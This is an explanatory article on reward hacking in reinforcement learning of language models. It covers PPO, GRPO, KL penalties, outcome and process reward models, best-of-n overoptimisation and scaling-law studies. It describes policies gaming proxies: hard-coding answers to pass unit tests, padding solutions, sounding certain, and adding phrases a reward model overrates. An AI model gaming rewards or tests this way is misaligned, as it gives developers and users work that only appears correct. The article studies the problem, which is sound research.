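# Reward hacking when language models are trained on learned rewards, and what step-by-step rewards change

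## What does it mean to train a language model against a learned reward?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and produces text by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it to predict ordinary text and then to imitate good answers. They usually then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Developers want a valid solution or a correct program, but the score usually measures something easier to check. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score but leaves the real quality of the answers unchanged or lower.

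The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token or step. The true reward is the quality the designers want, and the proxy reward is the measurable score that training maximises instead. The proxy often comes from a reward model, a second neural network that learns from labelled examples to predict the quality of an output. The proxy reward can be a single score for the whole output (an outcome reward) or a separate score for each reasoning step or line of code (a step reward).

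Take a small problem. Pens cost 3 dollars each; Maya buys 4 and pays with a 20-dollar note; how much change does she get? The answer is 8. Suppose the policy, sampled four times, writes these solutions:

| Solution | Reward for the final answer | Is each step correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 8 | 1 | yes, yes |
| 4 + 3 = 7, then 20 − 7 = 13 | 0 | no, yes |
| 4 × 3 = 14, then 20 − 14 = 8 | 1 | no, no |
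| 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 9 | 0 | yes, no |

The solution that starts from 14 contains two errors that cancel. A check of the final answer gives it full marks.

### The training loop

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the problem plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the current state with that token added, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

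Training repeats a loop: the policy samples solutions, a reward scores them, and an update shifts the network's weights a little. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, reduces the update, known as a policy gradient, to a product:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log π(a | s)

The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights θ to make token a more likely after text s. The multiplier Ψ measures how good the outcome was. The update makes the token more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. This stage needs no example solutions, because the policy learns only from its own scored attempts.

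The simplest choice for Ψ is the return, the sum of the rewards from that token onward. Classical reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, but Yang and colleagues note that almost no language-model training does. Without discounting, if the only reward is a 1 for the right final answer, every token of the sound solution has a return of 1, including both the decisive multiplication and the punctuation.

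Raw returns are a noisy signal, so practitioners subtract a baseline, roughly the expected score, and call the remainder the advantage. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token leaves the average update unchanged and can reduce the variance of the updates. The two standard algorithms differ mainly in how they get this baseline.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict from a partial solution how much reward is still to come. In the simplest version, the next token's advantage is the reward the solution goes on to earn minus this prediction. Suppose the value function predicts 0.9 after "4 × 3 = 12", but the solution ends in 9 and earns nothing. The next token's advantage is then −0.9. After "4 + 3 = 7" the prediction might be only 0.1, so earning nothing would give the next token an advantage of −0.1. PPO also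 clips the update, so that once a token's probability has moved a set fraction in the favoured direction, that batch pushes it no further.

The value function is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token. Because of these problems, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO drops the value function and samples a group of solutions to the same problem. To compute each solution's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward, which serves as the baseline, from the solution's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. For Maya's four solutions, the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1, −1. Every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage, so the solution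 with the cancelling errors is reinforced as strongly as the sound one.

DeepSeek sampled 64 solutions per problem and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. GRPO and its variants have since become common for reasoning tasks. If the solutions in a group are all correct or all incorrect, every advantage is zero, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect solution. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all the samples agree.

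### The KL penalty

Left alone, this loop would move the policy wherever the score led. The usual brake is a charge for moving away from the starting model, which turns the goal of training into

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a problem, y a solution that the policy π samples, r the proxy reward, and π_ref a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's samples, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If training has made the sound solution four times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty for that solution is β times ln 4. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is about 0.055, compared with a reward of 1.

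A reward model usually learns from the starting model's outputs, so it has to extrapolate when the policy's outputs move away from them. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty keeps the policy close to the reward model's training distribution. DeepSeek also tried repeatedly retraining the reward model on the policy's newest samples, mixed with 10% of older data.

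A KL penalty with β = 0.04 can slow the policy's drift toward high scores, but it only loosely limits where the drift ends. The policy that maximises the objective exactly gives each solution a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). At this β, the probability of a solution that scores 1, relative to one that scores 0, is e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times what it was under the reference model π_ref.

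PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO adds it to the training loss. Lambert reports that many reasoning set-ups omit the penalty, and *Reasoning Curriculum*, which rewards only correct answers, does so to encourage exploration. Omitting it seems easier to defend there than with a learned reward, because checking against a known answer gives the same result however far the policy has moved.

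### Where the score comes from

The classic reward model learns from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the choice into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

In practice r is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Suppose an annotator prefers the sound solution to the one with cancelling errors, and the reward model currently scores them 2.0 and 0.5. The predicted probability of that choice is σ(1.5), about 0.82, and the training loss is its negative logarithm, about 0.20. Training reduces this loss by widening the gap between the scores. Predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change none of them, and a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself.

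For problems with a definite answer, correctness labels can replace the comparisons. The reward model outputs a probability r that the solution is correct, and training minimises the cross-entropy −[c log r + (1 − c) log(1 − r)], where c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. This is called an outcome reward model because it judges the solution by its outcome. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected the labels automatically by sampling solutions from two models and checking each final answer. This method would label the solution with cancelling errors as correct. They accept such cases as noise because, in earlier work, the labels still produced good outcome reward models.

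A process reward model (PRM) uses the same loss with one term for each step. The hard part is deciding what a step's label should mean. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for local correctness from labels for value, meaning the chance that the step leads to the right final answer. The line "20 − 7 = 13" is correct arithmetic but very unlikely to lead to the right change for Maya, so a PRM could reasonably score it near 1 if trained on correctness labels or near 0 if trained on value labels.

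A verifiable reward needs no learned model, because a rule compares the answer with a known correct one, such as 8, or runs a program against its tests. Liu and colleagues consider reliability its main advantage, but note that someone must already have the answer or the tests, and that the reward usually comes only at the end. A learned reward model can score new problems and partial solutions, but it introduces its own errors.

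### Sparse and dense rewards

A single pass or fail grade at the end of a long solution is a sparse reward. Dense rewards give graded or more frequent feedback, which somebody has to produce.

The direct way to get step-by-step rewards is to pay people to mark every step. For the 2023 PRM800K dataset, which Yang and colleagues describe as the first use of this approach at scale, people labelled the individual steps of mathematical solutions. This marking needs skilled annotators and is expensive.

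Wang and colleagues replaced human annotators with sampling. To label a step, they gave the solution up to and including that step to another language model, which wrote eight independent continuations, and counted how many reached the known answer. The soft label is the fraction that succeed, a Monte Carlo estimate of the step's value. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. If seven of eight continuations from "4 × 3 = 12" reach the correct answer, 8, the soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1. If one of eight continuations from the incorrect step "4 + 3 = 7" goes back, multiplies, and also reaches 8, the soft label is only 0.125, but the hard label is still 1. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels because these fitted an ordinary language-modelling pipeline. Later work found that sampled labels were often worse than human ones.

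They then ran PPO with a reward at the end of each step. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for PPO with an outcome reward model. The result was encouraging in 2023, though the margin over the outcome reward was small. Liu and colleagues, who survey a much larger literature, find the advantage of process reward models less clear in reinforcement learning than in choosing among finished solutions, and report cases where outcome rewards did better.

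GRPO also has a step-reward version. *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step scores across the group and gives each token an advantage equal to the sum of the normalised scores from its step onward.

In code, tests can supply partial credit. For example, Maya's problem could become a request for a program that computes change from a price, a quantity and a payment, checked by ten tests. A program that fails only the test where the customer pays the exact amount earns 0 if the reward requires passing every test, and 0.9 if the reward is the share of tests passed. Yang and colleagues also mention rewards that compare the structure of the generated program with that of a reference program. They think that dense rewards can speed up learning, but that every added component gives the model something else to exploit.

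### Reward hacking and ordinary error

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. Many bad outputs do not fit that definition. The solution that ends "20 − 12 = 9" is wrong, but it scores 0, so training makes it rarer. The solution with the cancelling errors does fit, because it scores 1 despite its faulty reasoning and training makes it more common.

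Two mistakes that happen to cancel in one solution give training little to reinforce, because the same mistakes will not cancel in the next problem. Reward model flaws that recur across problems are more dangerous. Suppose a reward model overrates any solution that ends with a line such as "I have checked this twice", and 1 in 100 of the starting model's solutions ends that way. The flaw barely shows on a fixed test set. But if each round of training multiplies the odds of that line by 1.5, it appears in about 37% of solutions after ten rounds and about 97% after twenty. The same reward model is now scoring a different mix of solutions, so an accuracy figure from before training no longer describes how it performs.

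Training amplifies the reward model's errors when they overrate a solution, but not when they underrate one. If the reward model underrates a good style of solution, the language model learns to use that style less, so the error comes up less and less often. The language model loses some good solutions, but the problem does not grow.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) goes further and treats an optimised policy's exploitation of inaccuracies in its reward model as inevitable. The selection argument alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because training cannot reinforce the exploitation of a flaw that no sampled output ever reaches. There are also formal results on exactly when a proxy permits hacking.

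Models can also hack verifiable rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) includes among its standard examples language models that write trivial or hard-coded programs to pass unit tests. If the only test is Maya's purchase, a program that ignores its inputs and always returns 8 will pass.

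## Why does pursuing an imperfect reward produce degenerate outputs?

A degenerate output scores well under the proxy reward but has little or no true value, such as a long, confident solution to the wrong problem. If the proxy overrates an output, training can make that output common even if it was very rare at first. For example, a model might learn to add the line "I have checked this twice" because the proxy gives higher scores to solutions that include it.

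### Selection favours overrated outputs

The simplest way to optimise a reward is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. A model writes n answers to one prompt, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Likewise, the top-scoring answer out of 100 tends to be overrated, even if the reward model's errors average zero. Policy-gradient training repeats this selection in every batch, because overrated answers are more likely to have positive advantages.

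How much of a high score is real? Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the true reward to expect from an output with proxy score s:

E[true | s] = μ + (s − μ − ν) · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

Here μ is the average true reward and ν is the average noise. If the two variances are equal, an output that scores 4 points above average has an expected true reward only 2 points above average, and the other 2 points are luck. In this model, harder selection never does harm, because the expected true reward keeps rising with s. But Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall in their experiments, and concluded that the noise must violate these assumptions or that another effect was also involved.

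One possible violation is that bad outputs have noisier scores than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for problems with a definite answer. Let right answers have scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. The highest of n normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log n) above the mean. With few samples the means decide which kind of answer comes out on top, and with many samples the spreads do. So if right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

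n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, n* is about 260. Yano and colleagues then used six reward models from the upper part of a public ranking to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generating model. Right answers had a higher mean score, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance. Accuracy declined at large n in some of these settings and kept improving in others.

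Theory would predict that mixture. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how true reward varies with proxy score.

### The policy leaves the reward model's training data

Best-of-n only picks among outputs that the starting model would write anyway. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy away from the outputs that the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues briefly that more training data would not solve this.

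A reward model has limited flexibility, so probably no setting of its weights reproduces human judgement exactly. Fitting it therefore means accepting errors on rare outputs in exchange for accuracy on common ones. Unlimited comparisons between the starting model's outputs would give the best compromise for those outputs. But once training has changed the policy, the best compromise for its new outputs is generally different, and more comparisons between the old outputs do not correct the mismatch.

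The researchers illustrated this with a toy problem in which each action is a point in the plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The reward model ranked actions accurately near the starting policy. As the policy moved away from that starting point, the reward model became less accurate, and the true reward rose and then fell.

They also tried a repair for language models, which was to refit the reward model to the same comparisons at intervals during training, giving more weight to outputs that the current policy was likely to write. They tested it on a summarisation task, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. The larger model scored a 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after training with the repair. This supports the distribution-shift explanation, but the reweighting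 may not account for all of the gain, because the researchers also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the starting model. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. They also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to reduce noise, which pulls most of them close to 1.

A reward model does not always become inaccurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a learned reward designed to give well-calibrated probabilities that an answer is correct. During 100 training steps of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, measured on all 25,600 samples. This is encouraging, but 100 steps is a short run, and in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, which gave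 the policy little signal to follow.

### Signs of quality without the quality

Many reward-model errors come from rewarding a feature that merely correlates with quality. For example, people who compare solutions may favour longer ones because careful solutions tend to be longer. A reward model trained on their choices can lower its loss by rewarding length itself, which is a reasonable guess on the starting model's outputs. But during training, the policy can add length without adding care, for instance by padding step-by-step solutions, and length then stops being evidence of care.

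According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), preference models often favour longer answers, and answers with lists, emojis or other formatting, even when these add no substance. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured such biases in five reward models, including the leader of a public ranking. In one test they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers without otherwise changing them. All five models tended to score a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy at picking it dropped by 22.6% on average. A policy could raise its score under any of these models by sounding certain, whether or not it was right.

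Their results on length are less uniform. The oldest of the five models did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones of ordinary length, but it often picked the right answer when it was made wordier. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, sometimes made the opposite error, scoring a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

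Correcting one bias can also push the policy towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the learned reward. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions and held steady on multiple-choice questions. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels for all 600 steps, so the penalty caused the overconfidence and the loss of accuracy.

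Surface features can also mislead human judges. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human preferences made answers look substantially better to people, while the answers' correctness stagnated or declined.

### What the KL penalty permits

Whether the KL penalty keeps the policy away from outputs like these depends on β. The exponential formula for the exact optimum, stated earlier without a derivation, shows how. For a single prompt, the objective is

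J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

with both sums running over all outputs y. Define a candidate policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting this expression for r into the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves

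J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the unique best policy.

Now take a prompt with three possible outputs. A sound one has starting probability 0.60, proxy reward 1 and true reward 1. A mediocre one has starting probability 0.399 and earns 0.5 under both rewards. A degenerate one has starting probability 0.001, and the reward model gives it 3 although its true reward is 0. The formula gives these policies:

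| Policy | Sound | Mediocre | Degenerate | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| β = 1 | 0.706 | 0.285 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.749 | 0.183 | 0.068 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.015 | 0.820 | 2.63 | 0.17 |

At β = 1 the imperfect reward is useful, because the policy mostly moves probability from the mediocre output to the sound one. At β = 0.25 the degenerate output has about 82% of the probability and the average true reward is down to 0.17, even though the reward model is wrong about only one output in a thousand.

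The degenerate output starts out 600 times rarer than the sound one but scores 2 points higher. It becomes the more likely of the two when exp(2/β) exceeds 600, which happens when β falls below about 0.31. Making the degenerate output rarer at the start lowers this threshold only slowly, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the starting ratio. If the degenerate output were a million times rarer, it would still become the more likely one once β fell below about 0.14.

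The formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation, but real training may stop well short of it. Training also has to sample a degenerate output before it can reinforce it, and with groups of 64 solutions, an output of probability 0.001 appears in only about 6% of groups at the start. Measured true reward often rises and then falls, much as it does in the last column.

### Unhackable proxies are rare

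A designer can sometimes choose a proxy for which this never happens. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders, and unhackable if there are none. In its example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that gives a reward only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

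Their main theorem also covers policies that act at random, as language models do. It assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means that somewhere in the set all the action probabilities can vary a little independently of one another. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

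A proxy can rank every output correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a proxy scores them 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that always writes the middle output averages 0.50 in true reward and 0.60 in proxy reward. A policy that writes the best output 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 0.55 in both. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of its outputs' rewards, so two non-constant rewards rank all possible policies in the same order only if one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other.

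Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem, because the set of those policies also contains an open set. For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this theorem by excluding the case where the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on one line.

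The theorem does not show how much true reward a language model would lose, or whether training would ever move it from the better policy to the worse one. Training on the 0.6 proxy above would end at the best output and do no harm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem also does not cover the policies a network can represent, because they contain no open set. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so it cannot adjust the next-token probabilities after every text independently. Only some infinite sets of this kind allow unhackable proxies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is too restrictive to be useful, because it rules out nearly every proxy.

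### Heavy-tailed errors can defeat the KL penalty

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after this law, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They find that whether a KL penalty can make up for errors in the reward depends on how often very large errors occur.

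A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target score and any KL budget above zero, some policy exceeds the target within that budget. If the true reward is light-tailed, such policies can have an enormous proxy reward but a true reward no better than the starting model's.

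The construction raises the probability of extreme outputs very slightly. Suppose the chance of a score above x is x⁻³, and a policy assigns a total probability of 1 in 100,000 to outputs that score above one million. This adds at least 10 to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 10⁻⁵ · ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹⁸), or 0.0003. If the chance of a score above x were e⁻ˣ instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10. Heavy tails also invalidate the closed-form optimum, because Z becomes infinite and no best policy exists at any β.

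Their result for light tails is more hopeful. The optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution. The three-output example has no heavy tail but still ends with a low true reward, because the one large error belongs to the worst output and so the error is not independent of the true reward.

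The theorem proves that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would grow together. The problem cannot arise if the reward is bounded. A reward model's scores are always strictly bounded when text length is limited, so in practice it matters whether they look heavy-tailed over the relevant range. The scores that one 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model looked light-tailed, and a direct search for high-scoring token sequences found little to exploit. A policy that wrote the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the overoptimisation seen in practice comes from dependence between error and quality, whereas their theorem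 for light tails assumes the two are independent.

### Low test error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on held-out data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best available policy.

The three-output example has the same gap. On samples from the starting model, the reward model's average error is 0.001 × 3, or 0.003, and it ranks the better of two different outputs higher 99.6% of the time. Yet the optimal policy at β = 0.25 has a true reward of 0.17 out of a possible 1, a regret of 0.83.

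A small enough error would rule this out. If the average error on the starting model's outputs is ε, the error on any single output y is at most ε/π_ref(y). For a degenerate output with probability 0.001, an average error of 0.00001 would limit the error to 0.01. The bound is useless for long texts because each one is so improbable. The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340.

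An accurate reward model is not guaranteed to produce a good policy, but we can't infer from this how often it produces a bad one in practice. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models, so accuracy is at best an incomplete guide to how well a reward model will work in training.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a simplified model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy can gain more over the starting model than

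σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and a generous K, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million raises this limit by only about 38%.

Tests on fixed data are also a poor way to check whether a repair has worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed distribution of test outputs, even with access to the true reward, can tell a repair that removes a bias from one that shifts the policy towards another bias or lowers the true reward. Evaluating the optimised policy's outputs and tracking several features at once can distinguish these cases. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none came with the evidence needed to do this.

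## How does true quality change as optimisation continues?

Tracking true quality during training requires judging new outputs at many points, which is expensive when people do the judging. In 2022, Gao and colleagues therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and optimised a policy against the proxies. They could then compute both the gold and proxy rewards for any output.

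### The gold-model experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The training data came from 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and in each pair the answer with the higher gold score was labelled as the better one. The policy, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter model, was optimised by best-of-n sampling or by PPO. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

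To measure how far optimisation had gone, Gao and colleagues used the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4. They set the starting model's average score to 0. As d grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

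Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ for each method and reward model, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. In both formulas, the bracket is the average gain per unit of distance. For best-of-n, α is the gain per unit at the start, and β is the rate at which this average shrinks as d grows. In reinforcement learning, the average shrinks with the logarithm of d, so it declines more gradually. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to the reward model's errors on outputs unlike its training data.

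Setting the derivative to zero locates each peak. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0. For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances back into the formulas gives the heights:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |

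(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum best-of-n score, but by this algebra it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or about 148 samples, and has lost all of its gain by d = 4, or about 24 million samples. The reinforcement-learning peak is much more sensitive to the coefficients. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, it comes at a KL divergence of about 20, but lowering β by 10%, to 0.36, moves it to about 35. A small error in the fit can therefore put the predicted peak far from the true one.

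The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement-learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They did not make a comparable advance prediction with the reinforcement-learning formula, which also fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

An imperfect proxy does not always make true quality peak and then fall. A proxy that is off only by a constant, the example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), never produces such a peak under best-of-n.

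### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks in true quality. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with reward model size. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant and let only β fall as the reward model grew. By the formulas above, a lower β makes the peak higher and later.

More preference data also helped, but the coefficients did not follow a simple formula as the amount of data grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

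Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

At a given divergence, a larger KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. It made training settle at a lower divergence, on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could depend heavily on their training settings.

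They also caution against using KL divergence to compare different methods. PPO moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same gain, since a policy can change in many ways that don't affect the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when true quality was plotted against the proxy score instead, though PPO reached a higher peak.

### Limits of a synthetic gold standard

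The gold model makes the experiment affordable, but it leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want. It also gives perfectly consistent labels, whereas human annotators often disagree. If the gold model and the proxies share a flaw, a policy that exploits the flaw raises its gold score, so the experiment would understate the harm.

One of the paper's examples shows that the gold scores can be wrong. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole and had a higher gold score, 0.55.

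The general shape of the curves seems more secure than the exact coefficients, partly because it has turned up in quite different set-ups.

### Similar curves without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model. It uses the identity derived earlier, which writes the reward in terms of the optimal policy, the reference model and the constant Z. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels Z and leaves a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference model.

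Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation also occurs without a reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared their summaries with reference summaries. Under all three methods, the win rate tended to rise and then fall as the KL divergence grew, although the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. With a loose constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

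The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well. These data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but do not show which formula describes it.

The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, even though policy size had only a weak effect in the 2022 experiments. This may be because the policy in DPO also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model too.

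Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the problem to answers that don't appear in the data. Suppose the data contain two answers to a prompt, and one annotator prefers the first and another prefers the second. With a uniform reference model, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the policy gives these two answers equal probability, even if nearly all the probability goes to a third answer that nobody has judged.

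### How much preference data can buy

Since Gao and colleagues found no clean law for data size, Aouad and colleagues took up the question again in September 2026. Their ceiling on the achievable gain in true reward, given in full earlier, grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The argument for it has two parts, one for the allowed KL divergence K and one for the number of comparisons M.

The divergence K limits how much the expected true reward can rise. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is consistent with the 2022 curves, which rise roughly in proportion to d = √K before they bend.

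The number of comparisons, M, limits the quality the policy can reach because M comparisons include at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about the rest, whose expected quality is average. If a share p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of these is about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average.

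Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses comes close to this ceiling. When both budgets are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling.

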